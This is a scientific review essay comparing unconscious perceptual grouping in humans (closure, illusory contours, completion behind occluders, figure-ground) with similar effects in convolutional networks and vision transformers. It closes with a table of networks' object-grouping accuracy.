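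None of these studies gave people and networks the same task under the relevant conditions. In Lonnqvist and colleagues' experiment, people had 200 milliseconds before the mask appeared, which is long enough for recurrent processing. The fragmented objects from that experiment would make good primes for a masking experiment with the mask at 27, 40 and 53 milliseconds and an intact object of another size as the target. If unconscious grouping in people matches grouping in feedforward networks, unseen segments should help no more than we would expect from the averages for ordinary networks, and adding elements should make little difference.

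### Symmetry

Devyatko and colleagues list symmetry among the cues that group their unseen lines, along with closure and, for the corners, collinearity. But symmetry never occurred without closure in these primes, and it could not have indicated which key to press. A diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, and both have the same four mirror axes: vertical, horizontal and two diagonal. Symmetry might have helped to group the lines, but any priming that distinguished the two shapes must have come from something else. The experiments therefore give no reason to put symmetry on the masking list.

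The limited remaining evidence suggests that unconscious grouping by symmetry fails. *Perceptual organization and visual awareness* (2023) used partly covered shapes that people could complete in more than one way when they saw them. It reports no priming from the most symmetrical completion when the shapes were unseen. For unattended displays, *The symmetry-induced numerosity illusion depends on visual attention* links attention to the effect of symmetry on how numerous dots look. Neither result directly tests whether people can detect symmetry in a pattern they do not see.

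A network can detect symmetry in one pass, but not with a single layer of filters. If two pixels on opposite sides of an axis have values $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, a unit that signals symmetry must respond when the values are equal and not when they differ. Suppose it responds whenever $w_1a + w_2b + c$ is above zero. The two equal cases require $c > 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c > 0$, which together give $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. The two unequal cases require $w_1 + c \le 0$ and $w_2 + c \le 0$, which together give $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, so no choice of weights satisfies all four cases.

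One more layer solves the problem. Two units that set negative values to zero can compute the difference between the pixels in each direction, and a third can add them up:

$$|a - b| = \max(0,\, a - b) + \max(0,\, b - a)$$

The sum of these differences over all mirrored pairs is zero only if the pattern is symmetrical. This works for one axis in one place. To handle every axis, a network would need many such comparisons, with receptive fields wide enough to span both halves of the pattern. Training on photographs may or may not produce them. If a network could not detect symmetry, the most likely reason would be that its training never required it to, as with contours.

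A good test for both people and networks would use random dots mirrored about either a vertical or a horizontal axis, with new dots on every trial. No single dot or local cluster should then predict the axis, as long as the experimenter keeps dots away from it, because mirrored pairs near the axis would form small horizontal or vertical runs. If masked patterns that people did not see sped up their responses to visible patterns with the same axis, symmetry could be added to the list of groupings that occur under masking.

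## Closure, illusory contours and completion behind occluders

Closure makes separate strokes look like parts of one closed figure without adding a visible edge. A square drawn with gaps in its sides still looks like a square, although people can see the gaps. With illusory contours, people see edges that are not drawn, such as the sharp sides running between the notched discs of a Kanizsa square. In amodal completion, or completion behind an occluder, people perceive a shape as continuing where it is hidden. When a book lies across a plate, they take the plate to be round and to continue under the book, but they do not see the hidden rim. A Kanizsa square also produces amodal completion, because its discs seem to continue behind the square.

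An experiment can demonstrate closure by showing that fragments act as a group, but to demonstrate an illusory contour, such as the edge of a Kanizsa triangle, it has to detect something in the gap between the notched discs. A person or a network could respond to a Kanizsa triangle much as to a real one simply because the three notches face each other, without representing any edge between them. Many tests of people and networks cannot distinguish such a response from one that depends on an illusory contour.

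### How soon a Kanizsa triangle breaks through

The best-known evidence that people process Kanizsa figures unconsciously comes from Wang, Weng and He's *Perceptual Grouping without Awareness* (2012). They hid figures with continuous flash suppression (CFS), raised the contrast from zero to full over one second, and asked people to press a key as soon as any part of a figure appeared on the left or right. Ten people took 1,938 milliseconds to detect the triangle and 2,404 to detect the same discs rotated at random. Another twelve took 2,409 milliseconds for the triangle and 3,038 when every disc was rotated by 180 degrees, which keeps the display symmetrical.

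Like other breakthrough times, these are weak evidence, because people may notice some figures faster once part of them is visible. Wang and colleagues tried to measure that effect by blending the figures into the flashing patterns and showing the mixture to both eyes. The triangle's advantage fell from 466 to 77 milliseconds in the first experiment and from 629 to 175 in the second when the figures were shown this way, and they concluded that the difference arose during suppression.

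But the two conditions differed in more than suppression. In the control condition, the contrast rose over ten seconds, so people responded to figures at less than a quarter of full contrast. Under suppression, the figures had usually been at full contrast for some time before people saw them. A feature could have little effect on how quickly people detect a faint figure and still strongly affect how long a full-contrast one stays suppressed. Wang and colleagues say that their results are not direct evidence of illusory contours under suppression.

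In *No evidence for surface organization in Kanizsa configurations during continuous flash suppression*, Moors, Wagemans and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with two more kinds of figure. One was a set of four crosses, whose arms line up but produce no illusory surface. The other was a set of discs with curved notches, which produce a surface although none of their edges line up. If the surface helps a figure break through suppression, the notched discs should have an advantage over rotated copies of themselves, and the crosses should not.

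In the first experiment, with 20 people, all three figures broke through sooner than their rotated copies. The data favoured an equal advantage for all three by 53 to 1. In the second, with 20 other people, the ordinary discs and the crosses again had an advantage, but the data slightly favoured no advantage for the curved notches (a Bayes factor of 2.5). Neither result fits an explanation based on surfaces.

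Moors and colleagues suggest instead that people are most sensitive to horizontal and vertical edges, which the standard figures contain and the rotated ones mostly lack. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't account for all of them. A single cross broke through sooner in its standard orientation, as the explanation predicts, but a single notched disc did not. Edge orientation alone also can't explain the second experiment by Wang and colleagues, because turning a disc by 180 degrees leaves the orientation of its edges unchanged. The turn does, however, move those edges to the far side of the disc, away from the edges they line up with. Some sensitivity to collinear edges may therefore survive suppression, but this would be contour integration at most.

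### Looking for the contour itself

In *Contextual Illusions Reveal the Limit of Unconscious Visual Processing*, Harris, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2011) asked seven people to judge whether the illusory triangle pointed left or right, with and without flashing patterns covering the discs. The patterns left the space between the discs clear, so they would not have hidden any contour there. People were right 97 per cent of the time without the patterns and 51 per cent with them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

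At least one effect of context survived suppression. In another experiment, ten people compared two identical grey circles, one on the dark side of a background and one on the light side. The flashing patterns hid the background but had holes that left the circles visible. On trials where people reported seeing no background, they still chose the circle on the dark side as brighter 74 per cent of the time, though they could not say which side of the background was darker (51 per cent). The illusion weakened when the circles were larger, which put their borders with the background further from the visible part. Harris and colleagues conclude that the illusion depends on local processing at those borders, whereas the Kanizsa triangle requires the visual system to relate separate discs.

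Using CFS for this comparison has two problems. Neurons that combine signals from both eyes help produce illusory contours, so competition between the eyes may disrupt these contours directly. The bright flashing patterns could also mask a faint contour that the brain had formed. Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, addressed both problems by hiding the discs in other ways and adding a faint real triangle. If people can see the real triangle despite the masks but not the illusory one, the masks are not simply hiding everything faint.

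In Banica and Schwarzkopf's first experiment, a mask covered the positions of the discs for 300 milliseconds, then the figure appeared for 17 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 17. This sequence was shown three times. Seventeen people judged which way the triangle pointed. The experimenters had excluded two others who could not see even the real triangle under these conditions.

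The second experiment used a Kanizsa square. A tiny dot appeared near its left or right side, and people judged which side of the boundary the dot lay on. A visible edge makes this easier, so people's threshold, the smallest distance at which they succeed, shows whether they have an edge to guide them. Discs whose notches face outward mark the same boundary but produce no illusory edge. Flicker at 120 hertz hid the discs for half a second, which gave a slow process time to work.

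| Test | Discs visible | Discs hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Illusory triangle, CFS (Harris and colleagues) | 97% correct | 51% correct |
| Illusory triangle, masking | 99% correct | 51% correct |
| Faint real triangle, with and without the masks | 97% correct | 71% correct |
| Dot near illusory square, flicker | Threshold 0.08° | Threshold 0.20° |
| Dot near discs facing outward, flicker | Threshold 0.21° | Threshold 0.21° |

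A faint real square gave a threshold of 0.10°, so the visible illusory edge helped about as much as a real one. The hidden discs did not measurably help.

The dot task is the better of the two tests. If people had succeeded with the masked triangle, they might have done so by glimpsing the discs, as Banica and Schwarzkopf point out. Glimpsing the discs would help much less in the dot task, because the outward-facing discs mark the boundary equally well but gave high thresholds.

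The evidence that the illusory edge was absent is still modest. The Bayes factors for no effect were about 2.6 for the masked triangle and 2.5 for the dot task, which had only five participants, one of them Schwarzkopf. The 17-millisecond displays may also have been too short for a contour to form. Flicker avoids that problem, and Schwarzkopf and Rees had found priming with the same flicker, so some information about unseen shapes does reach the cortex. Other studies have found priming from masked Kanizsa figures, including one by Jimenez, Montoro and Luna with the mask at 53 milliseconds. Their results do not contradict these null results, because the notches in the discs could produce priming without any edge between them.

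On present evidence, the processing of illusory contours seems to survive inattention but not masking. Banica and Schwarzkopf describe a 2014 brain-imaging study by Vandenbroucke and colleagues in which people who reported seeing no Kanizsa shapes still responded more strongly to them than to control figures. Banica and Schwarzkopf object that the notches in the control figures differed in contrast, and that people reported their awareness only after the scan. In EEG experiments by Noorman and colleagues, activity specific to the illusion also survived the attentional blink, but it did not survive masking.

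This fits the view that illusory contours depend on feedback. Banica and Schwarzkopf cite experiments that used magnetic pulses to disrupt either a region of visual cortex that responds to objects or the earlier areas V1 and V2. Pulses to the object region abolished the illusion only if they came soon after the figure appeared, and pulses to V1 and V2 did so only if they came later. We would expect this order if the object region computes the surface and then sends signals back to the earlier areas.

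### Shapes behind an occluder

Amodal completion is harder to measure because the completed part has no visible edge. *Perceptual organization and visual awareness* used shapes that a person could complete in two ways. Local completion continues the visible outline smoothly behind the occluder, while global completion restores the most symmetrical shape. For example, if a circle covers one whole side of an octagon, local completion extends the two neighbouring sides until they meet at a right angle, and global completion restores the hidden side.

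The prime was a partly covered shape, hidden by colour-opponent flicker. It lasted 300 milliseconds because completion takes roughly 75 to 250 milliseconds, which is longer than sandwich masking can keep a prime hidden. People then identified a visible target as the locally or the globally completed shape. Priming was the improvement in performance compared with a neutral prime of two small squares. Each experiment with invisible primes had 27 participants, who performed at chance when they later guessed the primes' shapes. Each version with visible primes had 18 participants.

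| Partly covered shape | Completion when visible | Completion when invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Large circle with four bulges | Local and global | None |
| Circle with two round cut-outs | Local | Local |
| Five-pointed star | Local and global | None |
| Octagon | Global | None |

Kimchi and her co-authors conclude that people can complete a shape locally without awareness, but apparently only when the visible shape has a single, local completion. They found no unconscious global completion, even for the octagon, which has eight axes of symmetry. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Devyatko and Kimchi, who masked pairs of symmetrical or asymmetrical lines and found that unseen symmetry did not prime responses to visible symmetry. This is more direct evidence for leaving symmetry off the masking list.

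Local completion is only a tentative entry on the masking list, because the positive result comes from one experiment. After the covered circle, people responded 8 milliseconds faster to the local target and were slightly more accurate. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.031, but a two-sided test would have given about 0.06. If each of the four tests for local completion had a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19 per cent. The visible part of the prime also resembled the local target, since both had a single cut-out, so people might have responded faster without completing anything. The rule about single completions comes from the same four results that it explains.

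### Similar responses in object-recognition networks

Early tests of illusory contours in networks examined whether a network treats incomplete shapes like complete ones. In *Deep convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours* (2018), Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues tested AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. They replaced its output layer with a single unit and trained the connections to that unit to tell fat rectangles with complete outlines from thin ones. The network could then also tell apart Kanizsa figures that people complete as fat or thin rectangles.

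The notches of the discs alone reveal which rectangle is which, so this result is not evidence of an illusory contour. Baker and colleagues therefore used classification images, which show where random noise added to a picture changes the response. The gap between two discs contains nothing that distinguishes fat from thin, so noise there should not affect a system that only compares notches. If a system represents an edge across the gap, its response should change when noise falls where that edge would be. Baker and colleagues found a difference between AlexNet and people and concluded that such networks do not perceive illusory contours.

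That conclusion is too strong according to Kim, Reif and colleagues, in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (preprint 2019, final version 2021). They used triangles made of three corner fragments, either aligned or each turned in place. If $f$ is the list of activity values in a layer, their measure of closure is

$$C = \cos(f_{\text{aligned}}, f_{\text{complete}}) - \cos(f_{\text{disordered}}, f_{\text{complete}})$$

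where cos is cosine similarity, which Biscione and Bowers also used. In networks trained on natural images, the aligned fragments resembled the complete triangle more than the disordered ones did.

$C$ can show that a network responds to the arrangement of the fragments, but not that it fills in the gaps. Suppose a layer has three units for the triangle's corners, three for the middles of its sides, and three for corners pointing in other directions. A complete triangle activates the first six units, the aligned fragments only the first three, and the disordered fragments only the last three. The cosine between the responses to the complete triangle and the aligned fragments is $3/(\sqrt{3}\sqrt{6})$, or 0.71, and the cosine for the disordered fragments is 0. $C$ is therefore 0.71, even though neither set of fragments activates any of the units for the middles of the sides.

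In *Finding Closure* (preprint 2024, journal version 2026), Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues applied this measure to nine convolutional networks trained on photographs. With line fragments, five networks showed clear closure that grew with fragment length, two showed a little, and ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3 showed none. With Kanizsa triangles, six networks had very small effects and three had none.

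The second measure was the configural effect from Biscione and Bowers' dot experiments, which is positive when added elements make two images easier to tell apart. Here the added elements completed a square in one image but not in the other. Eight networks had a positive effect with line fragments and five with Kanizsa squares, but only when the gaps were short. No network showed an effect with Kanizsa squares when more than 40 per cent of each side was missing.

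Some networks ranked very differently on the two measures. MobileNet V3 showed no closure for line fragments on the first but had the largest effect for Kanizsa squares on the second. SqueezeNet V1.1 did well on the first and failed the second altogether. Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 showed some effect in all four tests. It is hard to say which networks show closure because the results depend so much on the measure, and neither measure tests for a contour in the gap.

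In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy instead of the similarity of responses. They retrained the last layer of nine networks to name complete polygons with 3 to 12 sides, then tested them on the same shapes with the middle of every side removed. Removing 10 per cent reduced accuracy drastically, although most networks stayed above chance until 20 to 30 per cent was missing. A person would have little trouble recognising a square with such small gaps.

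Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks do not show closure under this test. The task is stricter than a similarity comparison, but it tests both closure and the ability to generalize to a new kind of picture. The retrained layer had seen only unbroken lines, and every gap adds two line endings. These endings might alter the network's activity and reduce its accuracy even if an earlier layer still links the fragments. Training the retrained layer on other broken shapes and testing it on broken polygons would separate these explanations.

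### Adding feedback

Some researchers have built networks with feedback because feedback seems to help people see illusory contours. *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours* (2021) used a network in which later layers predict the activity of earlier ones, and the prediction errors are used to revise the network's activity over several steps. Pang and colleagues point out that a similar response to illusory and real contours is only indirect evidence that a network represents the illusory contour, since it does not show which features the two displays share. In their network the illusion also affected the reconstructed image, which is better evidence because one can inspect the reconstruction between the discs that induce the illusion.

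Networks have also had trouble with abutting gratings, in which two sets of stripes meet out of step and people see an edge along the line where the stripes end. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) cites earlier work in which convolutional networks and transformers failed to perceive these edges. It presents ICPNet, which has feedback connections, as the first network with a significant ability to perceive them. However, these edges may be a poor guide to Kanizsa figures. Banica and Schwarzkopf note that they may depend mostly on local processing, and that neurons in anaesthetised animals respond to them.

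Both results show that feedback can help a network represent a contour, but not that feedback is necessary, because a feedforward network trained differently might do as well.

### Training networks to fill gaps

A masked autoencoder learns by reconstructing photographs from which most of the patches are missing. Masking here means withholding patches from the network, and is unrelated to the visual masking used on people. The network's encoder processes the available patches, and its decoder produces pixels for the missing ones. When both are vision transformers, signals pass through them once, from input to output.

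In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) reduced the activity of certain attention heads in such networks to three numbers per position and displayed these as colours. The region of the Kanizsa triangle took on a different colour from its surroundings when the notched discs were aligned, but not when they were misaligned.

This is stronger evidence of a represented surface than a similarity score is, because the difference appears in the empty region itself. But Li and colleagues show it in selected heads and a few pictures, and a coloured region need not have a sharp edge. They also tested ConvNeXt, a convolutional network given the same kind of training. Its activity separated objects from backgrounds in 1,495 photographs, but this does not show that convolutional networks represent illusory contours.

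Training these networks further to classify photographs made them worse at picking out an intact image among versions with the same local textures but a scrambled layout. This could help explain why networks trained to name objects respond weakly to Kanizsa figures, although Li and colleagues describe the link between sensitivity to layout and Gestalt effects as only a correlation.

The same group's newest test makes the filled-in contour visible. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, gave a masked autoencoder Kanizsa squares with the gaps between the discs withheld and examined what it drew there. The gaps were 48 pixels wide. In some displays the notches suggested straight sides, and in others sides that curved inward or outward. Li and colleagues scored the drawn edges with

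$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of drawn edge pixels within two pixels of the expected contour and $R$ is the share of the contour with a drawn edge within two pixels of it.

Averaged over 20 displays, a network given extra training on 100,000 natural photographs scored 0.516. A copy trained instead on texforms, which are versions of the same photographs that keep textures and coarse form but scramble the objects, scored 0.263. The first network often drew extra edges, but its contours broadly followed the curve that the notches suggested. Kanizsa figures have no edge in the gap, so this shows that the network represented a contour absent from the original picture, which the similarity measures could not show.

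A network could produce such an edge by extending the nearest lines into the gap, but other displays show that distant parts of the image matter too. In contours made of separate segments, Li and colleagues kept the two neighbours of a missing segment fixed and rotated five more distant segments, which changed what the network drew. When they disabled 32 of the decoder's 128 attention heads, the error in the missing segment rose from 0.056 to 0.081, about the same error as when the segments were not aligned.

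They also compared local and global completion. In one display, the withheld patch could contain either a straight side or a fourth arm that made a symmetrical cross. The network trained on natural photographs tended to draw the arm. Its average squared error was 0.073 for the complete cross and 0.269 for the straight side. The network trained on texforms drew the straight side, with errors of 0.247 for the cross and 0.007 for the straight side. The result was weaker for a circle with lobes, where the network trained on natural photographs came almost equally close to both completions.

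### Beyond the masking list

At least one purely feedforward network therefore does more than people seem to do with displays they cannot see. The network produces edges between Kanizsa discs and can complete a cross by symmetry. In people, suppressed or masked discs produced no measurable contour, and the unseen octagon produced no global completion. Transformers also have other biases in how they complete shapes, and *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) traces one of them, a bias toward convex shapes, to particular attention heads.

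These results fit poorly with the conjecture that unconscious grouping is whatever a single feedforward pass can do. Networks trained to name objects respond weakly to Kanizsa figures, roughly as the conjecture predicts, but a network trained to reconstruct photographs responds more strongly without any loops. A network's training task seems to matter more here than the number of passes. The reconstruction network also didn't need training on illusory figures, whereas AlexNet detected long contours well only after training on them.

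A defender of the conjecture could reasonably reply that a masked autoencoder first analyses the whole image and then uses the result to produce local detail. In the brain, the second stage would probably need feedback from higher areas to V1 and V2. The network's decoder does similar work with additional layers instead of feedback, just as any recurrent network can be unrolled into a deeper feedforward one. The network's success shows that such contours do not require loops in principle. It does not show whether the brain can produce them during the first sweep, and the experiments with magnetic pulses suggest that it cannot.

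The difference in tasks also favours the network, because the autoencoder received no pixels from the gap and had learned to fill it with something plausible. A person looking at a Kanizsa square can see that the gap is blank, yet the illusion persists. In this respect the autoencoder's task is more like completing a shape behind an occluder than seeing an illusory edge.

Banica and Schwarzkopf's dot task would be a fairer comparison, because the gap stays in view. One could train a linear classifier on a network's activity to judge which side of a faint real edge a dot lies on, then test it on Kanizsa squares and on discs whose notches face outward. If the network represents an illusory edge, the classifier should locate the dot more precisely in the Kanizsa squares than with the outward-facing discs, as people do when they can see the discs.

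## Figure and ground, and the grouping of whole objects

A system can find an edge without working out which side of it is the figure. Through a small window, the left edge of a light square on a dark background looks identical to the right edge of a dark square on a light background. Both are dark on the left and light on the right, but the figure is to the right of the first edge and to the left of the second. A neuron or network unit whose receptive field is no larger than the window must respond to both in the same way. Figure-ground assignment therefore needs information from further away, either through a wider receptive field or through signals from other units.

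Grouping whole objects requires more than separating figure from ground. In a photograph of two horses, every patch on either horse is figure, so labeling patches as figure does not show which head goes with which legs. Grouping patches by appearance would not show this either, because the two heads probably look more alike than the head and hoof of one horse.

### A late signal in V1

In *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex* (1995), Victor Lamme recorded from V1 neurons while monkeys viewed screens full of short line segments or moving dots. In the line displays, the segments inside a square tilted one way and those outside it another, so only the tilt set the square apart. A V1 receptive field is about 1 degree wide, so a neuron whose field lies in the middle of the square receives input from only a few parallel lines. An experimenter can swap the two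 tilts so that the same lines fall in the receptive field as part of either the square or the background. Almost every neuron responded more strongly when its lines belonged to the square.

A simpler mechanism could produce some of this difference. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* explains that lines around a receptive field suppress a neuron's response most when they have the same orientation as the lines inside it. A receptive field near the edge of the square has fewer lines of that orientation around it than one in the background, so its neuron would respond more strongly even if nothing had determined which side was the figure.

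That explanation works less well deep inside a large square and does not easily account for the timing. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, V1 activity first reflects the tilt of the lines, then the boundary of the figure and then the figure itself, in steps about 40 milliseconds apart. The last step disappears when experimenters remove visual areas beyond V1, which suggests it depends on feedback.

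Anaesthesia also suppresses the figure signal in V1. However, *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports a weak figure signal in area V4, starting after 79 milliseconds, in monkeys given the painkiller fentanyl. The earlier V1 study used isoflurane, which causes loss of consciousness, whereas fentanyl does not, so the different results may come from the drug or the brain area. If the area matters, V4 might begin to separate figure from ground early, and isoflurane might only stop it from sending the result back to V1. The finding challenges the idea that all figure-ground processing waits for feedback to V1, but it does not show that such processing happens without consciousness.

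*Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* describes recordings from monkey V1 in which a masking pattern followed the figure after various delays. At intermediate delays, the mask weakened the figure signal but left the neurons' orientation selectivity intact. The monkeys' ability to find the figure with an eye movement correlated more strongly with the figure signal than with orientation selectivity. This fits Lamme's view that masking disrupts recurrent processing.

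*Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* offers another possible explanation. It builds on a model of spiking neurons that separates figure from ground with feedforward connections alone, and it attributes masking to inhibition between neighbouring neurons. The model cannot show how the brain separates figure from ground, but it shows that masking could remove the figure signal without disrupting feedback.

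### Unattended and unseen figures

In *The influence of inattention on the neural correlates of scene segmentation* (2006), Scholte, Lamme and colleagues had people do a task at the centre of a screen while textures, some containing separate regions, appeared around it. In one condition, the participants did not know about these regions and could not report them. In the other, they did a similar task but perceived the regions.

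Brain imaging showed that areas V1, V2, V3 and V4 responded differently to textures with and without separate regions. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, also showed a difference up to 240 milliseconds after the texture appeared. Neither difference depended measurably on whether people perceived the regions. Activity in area V3a did depend on whether people noticed them, as did activity at sensors over the parietal lobe at around 400 milliseconds.

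This is reasonable evidence for including texture segregation on the inattention list, and it agrees with Lamme's claim that masking and inattention interfere at different stages. It is weaker evidence for figure-ground assignment, because a brain that detected only the boundaries between textures would also respond differently to the two kinds of display. *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation* places border detection in an early stage and the coding of which side owns each border in a later one. The MEG difference lasts long enough to include both stages.

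None of these experiments tested whether a particular cue, such as convexity, assigns figure and ground when people do not see the display. Priming could test this, but the curve of a convex region's edge is enough to show which side is convex, so a neuron that responds to the curve could trigger the key press without assigning the edge to either side. The connecting lines could have had a similar effect in the experiment with masked dots. For now, the V1 recordings are the main evidence for leaving figure-ground assignment off the masking list.

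### Figure and ground in 25 transformers

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 ViTs trained in several ways. For each layer of each network, the researchers trained a linear classifier to label patches as figure or background in photographs with one dominant object. Classifiers for the best layers correctly labelled 95.8 to 98.2 per cent of patches in new photographs. A rule that used only a patch's position was right on 79.8 per cent, because people tend to photograph objects in the centre. Classifiers did much worse on networks with random weights, so the architecture alone does not explain the accuracy.

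To check whether the classifiers relied on texture, the researchers kept the outlines and filled the object and its background with random textures or colours. Without retraining, the classifiers were 85.8 to 98.6 per cent accurate, so they could not have been recognising only fur or grass. But a rule that chose the figure by its area, given perfect knowledge of the regions, scored 94.4 per cent, and nine of the networks scored lower.

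The artificial displays are a better test, because the researchers designed them so that rules based on area and position would fail. One kind showed a random shape surrounded by background, and another showed two regions divided by a curve, with the convex side counting as figure. The others showed stripes with parallel sides and columns with symmetrical outlines. All the regions had random textures or colours. The table gives the range across the 25 networks.

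| Cue | Best rule based on area or position | Classifier trained on photographs | Classifier trained on the same kind of display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundedness | 72.1% | 78.7–98.6% | 96.7–99.9% |
| Convexity | 55.0% | 55.5–73.0% | 87.9–97.7% |
| Parallel sides | 62.7% | 49.8–65.2% | 78.4–91.8% |
| Symmetry | 52.3% | 50.1–56.7% | 60.7–81.8% |

The networks clearly treat surrounded regions as figure, and most have a moderate bias toward convex ones. Only two do better than the area rule for parallel sides. The networks show no clear bias toward symmetrical regions.

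The last column shows that the networks encode more about these shapes than the classifiers trained on photographs reveal. In the best case, a classifier trained on the shapes themselves picked out the symmetrical ones 81.8 per cent of the time. So training on photographs can give a network some sensitivity to symmetry, but the network does not code symmetrical regions the way it codes objects in photographs.

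Figure-ground information usually peaked in the middle layers. Early layers did better than chance on photographs but were close to chance on the artificial displays, so their success on photographs probably reflects features that merely tend to accompany objects. Larger networks did better on surroundedness and parallel sides. Networks trained to recognise objects generally did worse than the others, though the DeiT III family was an exception.

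These results depend on the training labels, which marked the dominant object in each photograph as "figure". A classifier could therefore succeed by finding a compact object against a background, without representing which side each edge belongs to. The study also did not test people on the same displays. It describes the agreement with human cues as qualitative, and notes that researchers still debate whether symmetry affects figure-ground assignment in people.

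### Filling in a notch

*Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* examined a single network, BEiT, in more detail. BEiT learns by predicting withheld patches, like a masked autoencoder, but it predicts visual codes from a fixed set instead of pixel values. Arnold and Gröbner made 10,000 images of darts, which are four-sided shapes with a notch, and withheld the patches that covered the notch. BEiT usually filled these patches with the colour of the dart, completing a convex triangle, instead of the colour of the background, which would have preserved the notch.

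In a transformer, each attention head adds its output to a running total for every patch. Arnold and Gröbner could therefore measure how far each head moved the total toward one completion or the other:

$$A_h = o_h \cdot (w_{\text{figure}} - w_{\text{ground}})$$

Here $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and the two $w$ vectors stand for the codes that depict the dart and the background. A positive value favours the triangle. The running total stayed near zero through most of the network and moved toward the triangle only in the last layer, by amounts that varied widely between darts. One head in the first layer slightly favoured the triangle, and a much later head favoured the notch.

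Multiplying the output of that first-layer head by 0.3 reversed the preference, and BEiT then drew the notch. This shows that the head has a causal effect on the completion, but it does not show that the head is a dedicated convexity detector, because every later layer depends partly on the first. Arnold and Gröbner also tried factors from −2 to 2 on several heads. They tested only this one network.

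The late shift toward the triangle seems to conflict with the middle-layer peak in most of the 25 transformers, which included two versions of BEiT. The readout may explain the difference, because Arnold and Gröbner's measure detects a preference only once it is in the format of the output codes, whereas a trained classifier can find it in another format. The tasks also differ. Like the masked autoencoder that drew edges between Kanizsa discs, BEiT has to fill in a hidden region rather than decide which side owns a visible edge.

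### Two patches of one object

To find out whether ViTs also encode which patches belong together, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained classifiers on pairs of patches from photographs of scenes. The best one estimated the probability that patches with vectors $x$ and $y$ came from the same object as

$$p(\text{same}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

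where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$. The formula multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, so it can register whether they match. A classifier that gives each patch a score and adds the scores cannot do this, for the same reason that a single layer of filters cannot detect symmetry. It did much worse.

Accuracy reached 90.2 per cent with the large version of DINOv2, which learns without labels, partly by producing matching outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. It was 84.2 per cent with a ViT trained on object labels, 82.9 per cent with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and 76.3 per cent with a masked autoencoder. Always answering "different" would score 72.6 per cent.

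The masked autoencoder scored low even though its large version was among the best of the 25 networks at separating figure from ground in photographs, at 98.1 per cent. It seems that a network can encode which patches are figure without encoding much about which of them belong together, at least in a form this kind of classifier can detect.

In a test image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the individual cars, even the identical ones. Later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to keep similar objects apart and later discards that information. They also took the part of the activity that their classifier relied on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. Accuracy at outlining individual objects, measured by the overlap with the correct outlines,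 fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. This activity therefore carries information that a later readout can use, though they do not claim to have shown that binding causes good performance.

Two patches of one object are usually close together, so a classifier could do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested how the estimated probability changes with the distance $d$ between two patches of the same object. It roughly followed

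$$p(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

For DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, the probability on one set of photographs fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for those more than 15 patches apart, with a decay length $\lambda$ of about 5.5 patches. The classifiers also mistook two objects for one 12 to 13 percentage points more often when both were of the same kind. A simple comparison of patch similarity produced a gap about half as large.

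Singal attributes the decline with distance to the networks' representations, because all three types of classifier showed it. But all three were trained on pairs in which patches of the same object tended to be closer together than patches of different objects. If the patch vectors also encode position, a classifier could learn to treat distance as evidence against a match, even where the network represents the whole object well. Training the classifiers on pairs matched for distance would distinguish between these explanations.

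### People and networks judging the same dots

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) did match the distances, and they also tested people. They placed one dot at the centre of a photograph and another about 3 or 6 degrees away. Seventy-two students kept their eyes on the central dot and pressed a key to say whether both dots were on the same object. The analysis covered 255 photographs, each with four placements of the second dot, or 1,020 displays in all.

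People were right 90 per cent of the time. They responded faster when the dots were on the same object, and only then did greater distance between the dots slow them down. They also took longer when the photograph contained several objects of the same kind, which resembles the networks' confusion between similar objects.

For the networks, Adeli and colleagues took the vectors of the two patches under the dots and trained a small two-layer network to answer "same" or "different" on about 30,000 other displays. They then trained a similar readout to predict people's average response times, always testing it on displays left out of its training. These are the results for eight of the nine networks:

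| Network | Training | "Same or different" accuracy | Correlation with response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT | No labels | 91.9% | 0.35 |
| DINOv2 ViT | No labels | 89.0% | 0.32 |
| ConvNeXt, a CNN | Copied from a DINOv3 ViT | 86.7% | 0.32 |
| Masked autoencoder ViT | No labels | 80.7% | 0.31 |
| Original DINO ViT | No labels | 76.5% | 0.30 |
| ViT | Object labels, larger collection | 72.2% | 0.25 |
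| ViT | Object labels, smaller collection | 70.6% | 0.25 |
| ConvNeXt, a CNN | Object labels, smaller collection | 60.0% | 0.20 |

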